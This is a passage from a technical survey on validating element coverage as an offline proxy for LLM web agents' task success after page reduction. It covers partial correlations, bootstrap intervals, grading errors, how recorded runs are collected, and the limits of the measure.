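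Enomoto and colleagues address this with a partial correlation. They fit one line that predicts coverage from the reduction ratio and another that predicts success from it, then correlate what the lines leave unexplained. If C is coverage, S is success and L is the reduction ratio, the result for Pearson's r is

r(C,S given L) = (r(C,S) − r(C,L) × r(S,L)) / √((1 − r(C,L)²) × (1 − r(S,L)²))

Applying the formula to ranks gives a partial Spearman correlation. Suppose coverage and success have a correlation of 0.89. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with length, the partial correlation is 0.64/0.75 = 0.85, so length explains little of the agreement. If their correlations with length are 0.9 instead, the partial correlation falls to 0.08/0.19 = 0.42.

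Adjusting for length lowers Spearman's ρ only slightly on WorkArena, from 0.889 to 0.875, and raises it on WebLINX from 0.707 to 0.791. A rise can happen when length is much more strongly correlated with one of the scores than with the other. For example, if length had a correlation of 0.5 with coverage and 0.1 with success, the formula would turn 0.707 into 0.76. Methods with higher coverage therefore still do better after the adjustment. The adjustment may be incomplete, because it uses straight lines, which can't fully describe how coverage levels off as it approaches 100%.

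A study of software testing, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), shows how much such an adjustment can change the results. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs by drawing between 3 and 3,000 tests at random from each program's own tests. They then made small changes to the programs to create faults and counted how many each suite caught.

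Across test suites of all sizes, Kendall's τ between statement coverage and the share of faults caught ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. But larger suites run more code and catch more faults, and the correlation was always lower among suites of equal size. For the document library Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should not use code coverage as a quality target.

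Holmes and other researchers later disputed this way of controlling for size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that suite size is not a confounder. Size may increase fault detection partly by increasing coverage, and a change in the correlation after controlling for size can't show whether this is happening or size is causing coverage and fault detection separately. They also warn that partial correlations become unreliable when the variables are closely related, because holding one constant leaves little variation in the other.

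Holding suite size constant can even make a high correlation impossible. For one fault that Chen and colleagues examined, 91% of suites containing a tenth of the available tests caught it. Because so few suites missed the fault, even an ideal measure could not have had a correlation above about 0.56. This limit applies to studies that record only whether a suite caught a particular fault, so it doesn't explain the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of faults caught.

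The causal objection applies to web pages too, since keeping more of a page is one way to keep the entries that matter. But a developer with a length limit has to choose among methods that produce pages of about the same length. The partial correlation is more relevant to that choice, whether or not length is a confounder. The same check matters in robotics, where a larger training set can raise both offline scores and real-world success.

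### How much depends on the methods and pages chosen

A few unusual methods can produce a high correlation, as system D did in the invented example. Enomoto and colleagues therefore recalculated Spearman's ρ after removing each method with all its settings, then each family, and finally the full page.

| Configurations included | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.889 | 0.707 |
| All but one method | 0.852 to 0.923 | 0.621 to 0.784 |
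| All but one family | 0.841 to 0.921 | 0.632 to 0.819 |
| All but the full page | 0.878 | 0.686 |

The result does not depend on any single method or family. However, removing any one of them still leaves at least 20 configurations, ranging from very good to very poor.

The researchers also used a bootstrap to check whether the result depends on the particular pages they had. They drew 59 instances at random from the 59 WorkArena instances, allowing repeats, and recalculated every coverage score and the correlation. They did this 10,000 times, and did the same with the 42 WebLINX instances. The middle 95% of Spearman's ρ values ran from 0.827 to 0.913 on WorkArena and from 0.557 to 0.786 on WebLINX. The intervals for Kendall's τ correspond to 83–89% of pairs in the right order on WorkArena and 71–81% on WebLINX.

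These intervals extend further below the original values than above them. A typical draw repeats some WorkArena pages, so it contains only about 37 different ones, which makes coverage noisier and tends to lower the correlation.

The bootstrap resamples only the pages. It holds fixed the 32 measured success rates, which would change with new runs, and the 32 configurations, although another team might have tested different methods. The intervals are therefore too narrow to show how much the results could vary if the whole study were repeated.

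The choice of methods may matter most. Four settings of FocusAgent share the same model and prompt, so they provide less information than four unrelated methods would. If the study had only 11 independent points, one for each method, the standard formula for a Pearson correlation would give 95% intervals of 0.79 to 0.99 on WorkArena and 0.52 to 0.96 on WebLINX. These intervals are rough, because different settings add some information while methods in the same family are not fully independent. They still suggest that the correlation is reliably strong on WorkArena but could be anywhere from moderate to very high on WebLINX. A better bootstrap would resample whole methods as well as pages and tasks.

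Very few pages are enough to find a correlation. Enomoto and colleagues drew smaller samples of pages, five times for each sample size, and averaged the results. Spearman's ρ passed 0.7 with 4 pages on WorkArena and about 10 on WebLINX. It also stayed high when the pages came from a single model's runs or from other tasks.

Four instances can do this because the configurations differ so much. With four pages, coverage can take only five values (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), so at least 87 of the 496 pairs must be tied. The score can sort configurations into rough groups but can't rank them within a group.

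Comparing two similar methods takes many more pages. If one method keeps the failure set on every page where the other does, and on a few more, a sign test needs at least six of those extra pages to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The test calculates how likely chance alone would be to favour the same method on every page where the two differ. Six pages is a gap in coverage of 10 percentage points with 59 instances and 14 points with 42. Smaller gaps could easily be due to the choice of pages.

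### Noise in the success rates

The success rates used as the reference are uncertain too. The agent succeeded in 48.5% of its WorkArena runs when it used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and saw the full page (95% interval: 31.8% to 65.2%). The interval is wide because there are only 33 tasks, and another 33 might have been easier or harder.

All the configurations face the same tasks, so much of this uncertainty cancels out in comparisons between them, but a considerable amount remains. In the earlier table of methods at similar lengths, the evolved program was significantly better than only two of its five competitors, Prune4Web and BM25, in a task-by-task comparison. It was 7.6 points worse than the full page, with an interval from 22.7 points worse to 6.1 points better, so the runs can't establish whether removing four-fifths of the page hurt the agent.

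The agent's own randomness also adds noise. If the 132 runs behind each averaged WorkArena rate are independent, the standard error is up to 4.4 points for each rate and up to 6.2 points for the difference between two rates. When the true difference between two configurations is only 2 or 3 points, their measured order is close to random, so a proxy that ranks them correctly would often appear to be wrong.

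This noise limits the correlation that even a perfect proxy can reach. A standard approximation is

observed r ≈ true r × √reliability

where true r is the proxy's correlation with noise-free success rates, and reliability is the share of the variance in the measured rates that comes from real differences. Suppose the real rates have a standard deviation of 12 points and the noise has one of 4.4. Reliability is then 144/(144 + 19.4) = 0.88, and a perfect proxy would have an observed correlation of about 0.94.

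WorkArena's 0.944 is about that high, so noise can't be lowering it much. Noise probably isn't the main reason for the lower value on WebLINX either. Each WebLINX rate is based on 1,200 predictions and has a standard error of about 1 point. Even if the real rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, a perfect proxy would still reach about 0.95, well above the observed 0.855.

Noise is a bigger problem for guarantees about individual decisions. Viola examined four sets of real robot trials and allowed each true success rate to lie anywhere in its 95% interval. Under that assumption, each set had too few trials for even a perfect evaluator to guarantee a choice within 5 points of the best.

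### Errors in grading

More runs reduce random noise but can't correct a grader that misjudges them. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders' verdicts with those of experts on 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks. When the benchmarks' own rules marked a run as successful, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules counted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, for example, the expected answer is "Acadia National Park", and the rules reject a full sentence that gives the same answer.

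Such errors can change the ranking of agents because they lower some agents' scores more than others. On WebArena, the experts' assessments gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but the rule-based rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reversed the order. A proxy that ranked these two agents as the experts did would count as wrong if the rules were the reference.

The rules for WorkArena did better. Every run that passed them was a real success, although this doesn't show how many successes failed them. Grading errors are also less likely to distort a comparison of reduction methods than a comparison of agents, because the same policy model writes the answers in every configuration.

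Language models used as judges make different mistakes. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. WebJudge, developed by Xue and colleagues, lists a task's requirements, selects the most relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. With o4-mini, its precision on the same benchmark was 82.0%, but it was so strict that it underestimated success rates by more than the rules did. On live websites, it agreed with human judges on 85.7% of runs, and its estimates of success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. Newer models may judge better, but an evaluator can't know this without checking a sample by hand.

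### Why correlation falls among good systems

The *WebJudge* results also show what happens when an evaluator compares only systems of similar quality. The judge replaces human graders and is not an offline proxy, but the statistics work the same way.

| Agent | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
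| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% |

The judge makes two ranking mistakes, placing Agent-E above both Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5. Removing the two strongest agents leaves both mistakes in place but sharply lowers the correlations.

| Measure | All six agents | Without the top two |
|---|---|---|
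| Pearson's r | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| MMRV | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Top-choice regret | 0 points | 0 points |

An equally accurate proxy correlates less strongly with task success when the systems being compared are more alike. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because correlation depends on the spread of the systems as well as the size of the proxy's errors. Suppose a proxy predicts success rates with errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points. If its predictions for the systems have a standard deviation of 12 points, r is 12/√(12² + 4²) = 0.95. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 4 points, r is 0.71, and with 2 points it is 0.45.

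MMRV stays low in the example because the misordered agents are only 1 or 2 points apart. A low correlation among similar systems may therefore mean only that their differences are too small to matter. It can also mean that a developer can't use the proxy to choose between them, so it helps to report both the correlation and how much task success a developer would lose by picking the wrong agent.

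The configurations in the coverage study range from the full page to ten elements chosen at random, and a developer would reject many of them immediately. Removing one method or family at a time doesn't test how well coverage predicts success among the configurations a developer would consider, because each family includes settings that keep a lot of the page and settings that keep little. A more relevant test would use only the configurations with high coverage at a given length. Selecting by measured success rate instead would favour configurations that got lucky in their runs.

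### What to report

Most of the information needed to judge a proxy is already available once researchers have run the systems end to end. A minimum report would include the following:

1. The decision that the proxy is meant to support, with the proxy score, success rate, and number of tasks and runs for every system. Readers can calculate most other measures from these. None of the validations that Viola collected states its decision in full.
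2. The share of pairs in the right order, top-choice regret, MMRV and the largest gap between two misordered systems, all among systems that meet the same constraint, such as a length limit.
3. The correlation between success and the simplest alternative measure, which for coverage is the reduction ratio, as well as the partial correlation that adjusts for it.
4. Results with each method and family removed, and an interval based on resampling pages, tasks and whole methods.
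5. The correlation between success rates from separate runs of the same systems, which shows how noisy the reference is.
6. A human check of some graded runs, including runs that the grader marked as failures.
7. The same measures for only the systems near the top of the proxy's ranking.

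## How the choice of recorded runs affects the measure

Coverage is calculated from failure sets that come from a small number of runs by three models, on particular tasks and on websites as they were at the time. Other runs would have produced different failure sets, and perhaps a different ranking of reduction methods. Enomoto and colleagues found that coverage still tracks task success when the runs come from a single model or from other tasks on the same software. There is much less evidence about weaker policy models, other platforms, and the pages that agents reach after making a mistake.

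### Runs from a single model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied 23 of the 59 WorkArena instances, GPT-5.1 supplied 21 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15. For WebLINX, they supplied 14, 13 and 15, respectively. When Enomoto and colleagues computed coverage from one model's instances at a time, Spearman's ρ with the success rates ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 on WorkArena and from 0.66 to 0.71 on WebLINX. With all the instances together, ρ was 0.889 on WorkArena and 0.707 on WebLINX, so relying on one model weakens the correlation only slightly, if at all.

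The models that produced these runs (the collectors) are different from the policy models whose success rates were measured. Coverage would not predict those success rates if the failure sets reflected only the collectors' quirks.

However, this test could easily miss moderate differences between collectors, because almost any sensible set of pages can roughly rank configurations this varied, as the results with very small samples showed. With 13 instances, a single page moves coverage by 7.7 percentage points. One collector's runs could favour a type of reduction method by that much and hardly change the correlation. A more sensitive check would compare how each collector's pages rank methods of similar length, separately for each policy model.

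Recorded runs probably differ depending on which agent produced them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that record each meaningful step an agent takes, such as searching or opening an item. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed 85.3% and 82.7% of the tasks, respectively. On a question-and-answer site, however, the Claude agent was 30 percentage points more likely than the GPT agent to use navigation where the shortest solution called for it, and 6.7 points less likely to open an item's details. Runs from only one of these agents would contain too few of the pages that the other relies on.

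### Policy models unlike the collectors

It is less clear that coverage works for a policy model much weaker than the collectors. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested models of varying ability on 330 WorkArena tasks in *Read More, Think More*, once with the full HTML of each page and once with its much shorter accessibility tree.

| Model | Success with accessibility tree | Success with full HTML |
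|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

The first three models, which are the collectors, all did better with the full HTML, but most of the weaker models did worse. One reason is that gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that didn't exist when given the longer input.

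Coverage can't detect this reversal, because deleting more of the page can never raise the score. If long pages confuse a model, coverage would still rank the full page above shorter versions that work better. The comparison isn't exact, because an accessibility tree rewrites the page, while the methods scored by coverage only select parts of it.

Like the collectors, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did better with the full page, completing 48.5% of the WorkArena tasks, compared with 36.4% with the accessibility-tree filter. The high correlation for coverage therefore comes from policy models that, on average, did best with the full page. A developer who wants to use a small model should run a few configurations end to end before trusting the ranking.

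Policy models stronger than the collectors could also cause problems. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) examines methods that use other models' results to estimate a model's benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When fitted to weaker models and applied to the top 30%, all but one of these methods did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that predicting a model's scores is easier when the data include a closely correlated model or recently released ones. Predicting model scores is a different problem from ranking reduction methods, so this is only a loose parallel, but it still makes sense to include a collector that resembles the intended policy model.

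### New tasks on familiar software

In their main results, Enomoto and colleagues used the same tasks to build the failure sets and to measure success. To test whether coverage also predicts success on other tasks, they randomly split WorkArena's 33 task types into two groups. They computed coverage from one group and success rates from the other, then swapped the groups. They did this for 50 random splits. Spearman's ρ between coverage and success rate averaged 0.838 over the 100 results, and the lowest value was 0.748.

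The fall from 0.889 to 0.838 probably overstates the effect of unfamiliar tasks. Each result uses only about half the instances and half the tasks, which makes both coverage and the success rates noisier. Splitting the instances at random, without separating the task types, would show how much of the fall comes from the smaller samples.

Enomoto and colleagues also computed coverage on instances from separate runs. The correlation ρ was 0.818 on WorkArena (81 instances) and 0.774 on WebLINX (249 instances). The WorkArena runs cover the same 33 task types with different random seeds, which change details such as the values to enter. This makes the WorkArena test easier than the split, but its correlation is slightly lower.

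One possible reason is that the researchers had trained 6 of the 32 configurations, the evolved programs and the fine-tuned retriever, on these instances. Training would raise those configurations' coverage on these pages more than it would raise their success rates. Recalculating the correlation without the six would show whether this matters.

All the WorkArena tasks run on ServiceNow, so even unfamiliar task types share its menus, forms and attribute names. An agent can need different information on other websites. Deleting all text lowered coverage by 30.5 points on WorkArena and by 59.5 on WebLINX. Deleting every id attribute lowered coverage by 16.9 points on WorkArena, but id was not among the five most important attributes on WebLINX.

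These differences change the ranking of methods. BM25 did about as well as dense retrieval on WebLINX but worse on WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow. A developer who used ServiceNow instances to choose a method for shopping sites might reject BM25 for a weakness that wouldn't matter there. The task split supports using coverage for new tasks on a platform the developer has already sampled, but for a new platform the developer needs instances from that platform.

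### Entries missing from the agent's report

When Enomoto and colleagues rebuilt the WorkArena failure sets using additional candidate elements as well as the agent's own report, ρ fell from 0.89 to 0.78. The added candidates were the top five elements from BM25, the top five from dense retrieval, and up to five neighbours of the element the agent acted on.

Much of the fall comes simply from comparing different runs, although they attribute it to ddmin settling on less informative entries. The 0.89 comes from the original runs, while the wider sets come from the separate runs with different seeds. It would be fairer to compare the wider sets with self-reported entries from those separate runs.

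| Candidates | Runs | Spearman's ρ | Partial ρ, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Original | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Self-reported | Separate | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Wider set | Separate | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Changing the runs lowered ρ by 0.07, and adding candidates lowered it by another 0.04. After the adjustment for length, adding candidates made almost no difference.

The remaining gap could come from the choice of candidates. The methods scored by coverage include BM25 and dense retrieval, which keep at least ten elements in every setting. Each therefore always keeps its own top five and automatically gets credit for any failure set made up of those elements. This would raise BM25's coverage in particular, even though agents using it often fail.

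Repeated information on the page could also contribute, because deleting more of the page is more likely to remove every copy of it, and coverage then requires all of those copies.

The similar numbers of instances are more reassuring. The separate runs produced 81 instances from self-reported entries and 83 from the wider set. If agents often depended on entries they hadn't reported, deleting those as well should have caused many more failures. This is only weak evidence, because Enomoto and colleagues don't give the number of failures at each stage. A better test would use the same runs throughout and choose the extra candidates at random.

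### Tasks without a successful run

Only successful runs supply instances, which excludes 36 of the 99 WorkArena runs and 571 of the 900 WebLINX runs before the deletion tests begin. Enomoto and colleagues don't report how many tasks this eliminated altogether. Each of the three models attempted each task once, so the 63 WorkArena successes must cover at least 21 of the 33 tasks, leaving at most 12 with no successful run. On WebLINX, as many as 190 of the 300 items may have none. The 42 WebLINX instances that remain after the deletion tests come from at most 14% of the items used to calculate the success rates.

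The missing tasks, which no collector completed, matter little if the policy model can't complete them either, because a task that fails with every reduction method doesn't affect how the methods rank. But a stronger policy model may complete some of these tasks, and coverage provides no information about which parts of their pages the model needs.

Selecting successful runs can also make a measure look better than it is. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) score a coding agent's run by comparing it with a graph of several successful runs on the same task. They required five successes per task, which left 47 of 60 tasks and 1,815 of 2,614 runs.

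In a pilot study, Sahoo and colleagues measured how often a successful run scored higher than a failed one. This rose from 78% to 86% when they merged six runs instead of five. However, some of the larger graphs exceeded the scoring limits, so the number of test cases they could score fell from 31 to 13 out of 41. They attribute the improvement to survivorship bias, because the easier cases remained.

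Successful runs aren't always efficient, either. In 10.7% of the successful runs (0.5% to 23.2%, depending on the model), the coding agent worked poorly, for example by repeating failed attempts or not checking its changes. A web agent that takes a detour before succeeding would similarly record pages the task didn't require. Enomoto and colleagues sample up to ten steps per run, so a long detour can take up much of the sample. The deletion test should remove many of these steps, because an agent can usually finish the task without information from an irrelevant page.

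### Routes that no run took

Agents can often complete a task in more than one way. For example, an agent might reach a list of incidents through a menu or by typing in a search box. Each WorkArena task has one recorded run from each of three models, and therefore at most three recorded routes. Enomoto and colleagues acknowledge that coverage misses elements that only other routes require.

In the deletion test, if the menu is removed but an agent still completes the task using the search box, the step produces no instance, so coverage doesn't wrongly treat the menu as essential. But if no recorded run used the search box, the collection lacks the search results page, and a reduction method could delete every result from that page without losing coverage.

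*MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, suggests that recording most of the sensible routes is feasible. Its developers found that an app screen has about 56 interactive elements on average, but only 1.7 matter for a given task. Different routes also tend to lead back to the same screens after a few steps. For posting a comment on Weibo, a Chinese social network, seven recordings covered every valid route, and merging them into a graph and checking it took less than ten minutes. This was only one task of about 15 steps, and others may need more recordings.

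The choice of runs can affect the measure a great deal. Sahoo and colleagues scored one coding task using ten combinations of successful runs, each merged in six orders. The combination accounted for 64.1% of the variation in the results, and the order accounted for the rest. A builder can check coverage similarly by leaving out one run at a time and seeing which methods change rank.

### Pages reached after a mistake

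Successful runs contain few of the pages that follow a mistake, such as an error message or the wrong form. A policy model given shortened pages may reach these pages more often, because missing information leads to wrong clicks. Whether it then recovers depends on whether the reduction method kept the warning and the "Cancel" button. Coverage computed on successful runs mostly omits these situations, which end-to-end evaluation includes.

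Current agents don't often undo their mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs on desktop computers up to a chosen step, then had a model take actions that led the task off course. They let the agent continue and checked whether it restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model they tested, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Explicitly instructing agents to return to the earlier state raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Agents can sometimes complete a task without undoing a mistake, so these figures understate how often they succeed after one. The figures still suggest that a builder who waits for recoveries to occur on their own will collect very few.

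The same replay method can create them deliberately. *ReTerm* (2026), which trains command-line agents, uses real failures instead of artificial ones. It restores the state in which an agent failed, has a stronger model continue from there, and keeps only the continuations that pass the task's own check. This produced about 10,000 recoveries. For coverage, a builder could run the deletion test on the pages in such recoveries. Real failures are preferable where available, because artificial mistakes may lead to pages that agents rarely reach.

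### How quickly records go out of date

Stored pages go out of date when the website changes, but an evaluator can keep computing coverage on them for years without any sign of this in the score. Studies of benchmarks on live websites give some idea of how quickly pages go out of date.

*WebCanvas* (2024) re-examined 780 tasks from Mind2Web about a year after its release and discarded 96 (12%) because websites had changed. Xue and colleagues found 47% a year later, but they also counted tasks that were still possible but whose recorded solution no longer worked, so the two figures don't give a rate of decay. Their definition is more relevant to stored runs.

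Papers also differ on which tasks to exclude from WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) excludes 55 tasks as outdated beyond repair, following a list from the developers of the agent Browser Use. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), many of the tasks that Browser Use excluded were difficult rather than outdated. *Back to Basics* (2026) removes 107 tasks that are outdated or that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. Removing them raised one agent's success rate from 60.3% to 69.2%, so how researchers handle expired tasks can affect the score as much as a real improvement in the agent.

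A redesign is especially damaging for coverage because failure sets often contain class and id attributes, which developers can change without altering anything a user sees. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) recreated three kinds of website in six versions from different periods of the web. Written plans can be reused across versions, unlike recorded runs. People refined a plan for each task on a single version, and an agent then followed it on all six, succeeding on 757 of 768 training tasks. A builder who stores such plans can use them to collect new runs after a redesign.

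Replaying the recorded actions on the current website can show when the runs need updating, and it takes browser time but no model calls. If a growing share of the steps no longer match the site, the collection is becoming outdated. *WebCanvas* includes tools that detect such mismatches automatically. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research tasks, uses regular manual checks of its tasks and archives each old version so that earlier results remain interpretable.

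### Why the instances aren't public

Enomoto and colleagues have not released their instances. ServiceNow's terms of use prohibit redistributing the WorkArena pages. WebLINX's licence allows non-commercial sharing, but the researchers decided not to redistribute its pages because they come from third-party websites. They published the construction procedure, the reduction methods and the evaluation settings instead.

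Another team therefore has to repeat the whole construction before it can score a method. Its failure sets will also differ somewhat, because agents act partly at random, so its scores won't be directly comparable with the original ones. Outsiders also can't check whether the original 59 failure sets make sense. Publishing the task seeds, recorded actions and failure sets without the pages might let others rebuild the instances on their own ServiceNow account, if the terms permit it. Websites that researchers build and host themselves, like those of Chung and colleagues, avoid the problem of third-party pages but are less realistic.

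### A collection protocol

The WorkArena construction produced about 0.6 instances per run and needed about 45 model calls for each instance. At that rate, 200 instances would take about 340 runs, or three to four per model on each of the 33 tasks, and 8,900 calls. The six extra pages needed to separate two similar methods would then be a gap of 3 points in coverage instead of 10. A builder with this budget could proceed as follows:

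1. Use at least three collectors from different developers, including one that resembles the intended policy model. Compute coverage for each collector separately and investigate any method whose rank changes.
2. Run each task several times with each collector, and continue until new runs stop revealing new routes. Keep a list of the tasks that no collector solves, and try them again when a stronger model is available.
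3. Add pages from mistakes that an agent went on to correct. Report coverage on them separately, because their share of the collection is the builder's choice and may not match how often agents make mistakes.
4. Set aside whole task types, and at least one whole website if the reduction method has to work on several. Don't use them to train or select methods.
5. Record the date and software version of every page, and set a date for the next refresh. Replay the recorded actions before then, collect new runs if many steps no longer match, and rescore all the methods on the new version.

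## What element coverage cannot show

More and newer runs can improve the failure sets, but coverage still measures only how much of those sets a page keeps. A page can keep a whole failure set and still be useless to the agent, or lose part of one and still work. Coverage also doesn't measure the effects of the page's format and layout, what the agent remembers from earlier pages, or how well it uses what it reads. An evaluator can check for most of these problems with a few model calls, and for some with none.

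### Keeping one set and keeping enough

Suppose that an agent always acts the same way on the same page, and that keeping more of a page never hurts. The second assumption means that if deleting some entries makes the agent fail, deleting those entries and others makes it fail too. Enomoto and colleagues don't work out what coverage implies under these assumptions, but it follows from their definitions. If K is the set of entries that a reduction method keeps, then

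the agent succeeds if and only if K contains at least one entry from every failure set.

If K contains nothing from some failure set, the method has deleted that whole set, so the agent fails. Conversely, if the agent fails, the deleted entries form a failure set, and K contains none of them.

Coverage instead requires every entry from one failure set. In the earlier date-field example, either the visible label (entry 3) or the attribute that repeats it (entry 6) was enough, so {3, 6} was a failure set. Suppose the page also has a note giving the required date format (entry 9), which the agent needs but didn't report, and nothing else on the page matters. Then {9} is also a failure set, but the search never finds it, and coverage checks only for {3, 6}.

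| Entries kept | Coverage | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | credit | succeeds |
| 3, 9 | no credit | succeeds |
| 3, 6 | credit | fails |
| 9 | no credit | fails |

Keeping the whole set is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, because the agent succeeds with entries 3 and 9 but fails with entries 3 and 6.

An evaluator can also use the same instances to measure the share of pages on which a method keeps at least one entry of the set. Under the two assumptions, the agent fails on all the other pages, so it can handle at most this share. Calculating it takes no model calls. If a method scores 60% on coverage and 75% on this looser measure, redundant cues could account for up to 15 points of its apparent losses.

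On WorkArena, though, putting back one entry of the set may not be enough for the agent to succeed. The ddmin search counted a test as a failure only if the agent repeated its original mistake, so the agent may have made a different mistake when an entry was put back. It could then need several entries, or all of them.

### The create-user menu and the single-entry sets

WorkArena's create-user task shows how hard it is to interpret a failure set on its own. The task's failure set has four entries: the tag and id attribute of the date format menu, and the value and text of the option "dd/MM/yyyy". BM25 doesn't keep all four even when it keeps 500 elements, and dense retrieval keeps all four only when it keeps at least 100, because "dd/MM/yyyy" shares no words with the task. The evolved program keeps them because its rules preserve all menus and options.

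The agent might well manage without the option's text if the value attribute contains the same string, but it could hardly choose the right date format from the menu's id attribute alone. It probably needs two or three entries.

The last round of ddmin puts back one entry at a time. A builder who saved the agent's actions from that round can look up whether the agent acted correctly or made a new mistake. For the create-user page, at most ten more calls would test every combination of two or three entries.

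Most sets don't have this problem, because 80% of them on WorkArena and 71% on WebLINX have a single entry. The agent needs that entry, so a page that lacks it should fail the coverage check. The looser measure can therefore exceed coverage by at most 20 points on WorkArena and 29 on WebLINX.

A method can keep the set's single entry and still delete the element the agent needs. In the filter-incident-list task, the set contains only the class attribute of menu a1176, but the agent has to use menu a1141. A method that kept the attribute but deleted a1141 would get a full coverage score for a page on which the agent can't act. Target-element recall would detect the deletion. Every stored run already records the target, so there is little reason to report coverage without target-element recall.

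For a more general check, the builder can delete all the entries the agent reported except those in the failure set, then call the agent once. If the agent acts wrongly, it needs something outside the set. This would take only 59 calls on WorkArena.

These gaps matter less for ranking ordinary reduction methods, which apply the same rules to the whole page. A method that keeps one needed menu usually keeps others, so a single entry can indicate how it treats many similar entries.

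### Sets that are enough

A builder can also look for a sufficient set, which is a set of elements that lets the agent succeed even if everything else is removed. In the date-field example, the smallest sufficient sets are {3, 9} and {6, 9}. Under the same assumptions, a measure that requires every element of a sufficient set never passes a page on which the agent would fail. It can still reject a usable page, for example if the builder knows only about {3, 9} and the method keeps 6 and 9 but not 3.

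*ContextBench* (2026) provides sets of necessary code for 1,136 software issues. Experts started from the developers' own fix and traced the code needed to write it. In most cases, they then gave GPT-5 only that code and accepted the set if at least one of the model's attempts passed the tests. A second expert removed anything redundant. For 82 issues with two equivalent fixes, the sets derived from each fix overlapped by 95% on average, so scoring against one set may rarely reject a good alternative in code.

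Agents that find more of this code tend to solve more issues, but the strength of the relationship depends on how finely recall is measured. *ContextBench* compares five coding agents that all use GPT-5. Its results give a Pearson's r with the share of issues solved of 0.86 for file-level recall and 0.34 for line-level recall. Neither value is reliable, because there are only five agents and their success rates all lie between 45.2% and 51.2%.

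For agents that call software tools, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses a simpler rule. Several agents attempt each task, and a tool is critical if it appears in every successful run:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ

where Sⱼ is the set of tools in the j-th successful run. The tools in each run form a sufficient set, and anything that belongs to every sufficient set is a failure set by itself. But if an agent needs one of two interchangeable search tools, and different runs use different ones, the rule counts neither as critical. A tool that all the runs happened to use may also be replaceable. Disabling the tool and running one agent again would reveal the second problem, and disabling both search tools would reveal the first.

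### When a shorter page works better

Keeping more of a page can hurt some agents. In *Read More, Think More*, weaker models did better with a page's accessibility tree than with its full HTML. Format doesn't explain the difference, because when Enomoto and colleagues wrote both versions in the same tagged format, gpt-oss-20b still completed 48.2% of tasks with the tree and only 27.6% with the HTML.

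Longer pages can also hurt stronger models on some tasks. With GPT-5.1 at high effort, full HTML added 8.8 points to the overall score through list-filtering tasks and 6.7 through sorting tasks, but form-filling tasks took away 1.8. The largest loss for gpt-oss-20b was 11.2 points off its overall score, from tasks that involved ordering items in a catalogue.

Because an accessibility tree rewrites the page, these results don't isolate the effect of deleting distractions. Sam-Bodden (2026) comes closer to isolating it in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the files it had to change for 70 software issues, either whole or cut down to the code around the necessary edits, and checked that both versions contained every line to be changed. The model resolved 19 issues with the whole files and 25 with the shorter ones, which were about a quarter as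 long.

This result is weak evidence of distraction. The model resolved seven issues with only the shorter version and one with only the longer version (p = 0.07), and the shorter version also indicated roughly where to make the changes. When Sam-Bodden reran the shorter version with identical inputs, the model resolved 23 issues instead of 25, and six of the 70 outcomes changed.

Chung and colleagues varied the number of distractions directly, using websites where some items look like the target in a list of results but differ on their detail pages. With three such items instead of one, the Claude and OpenAI agents kept about 90% of their success in finding the target, while the four weaker agents lost 26% to 49% of theirs. Part of this drop may come from the extra pages an agent has to open, so the drop doesn't show how much deleting the false matches would help.

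The evidence for distraction is good for weak models and only suggestive for strong ones. In the coverage study, no reduction method did better than the full page on average. But if distraction does matter, an entry may not be strictly necessary even when it forms a failure set by itself. In the filter-incident-list task, the agent clicked the link a1166 when the class attribute was missing. If the method had also deleted that link, the right menu might have been the obvious choice.

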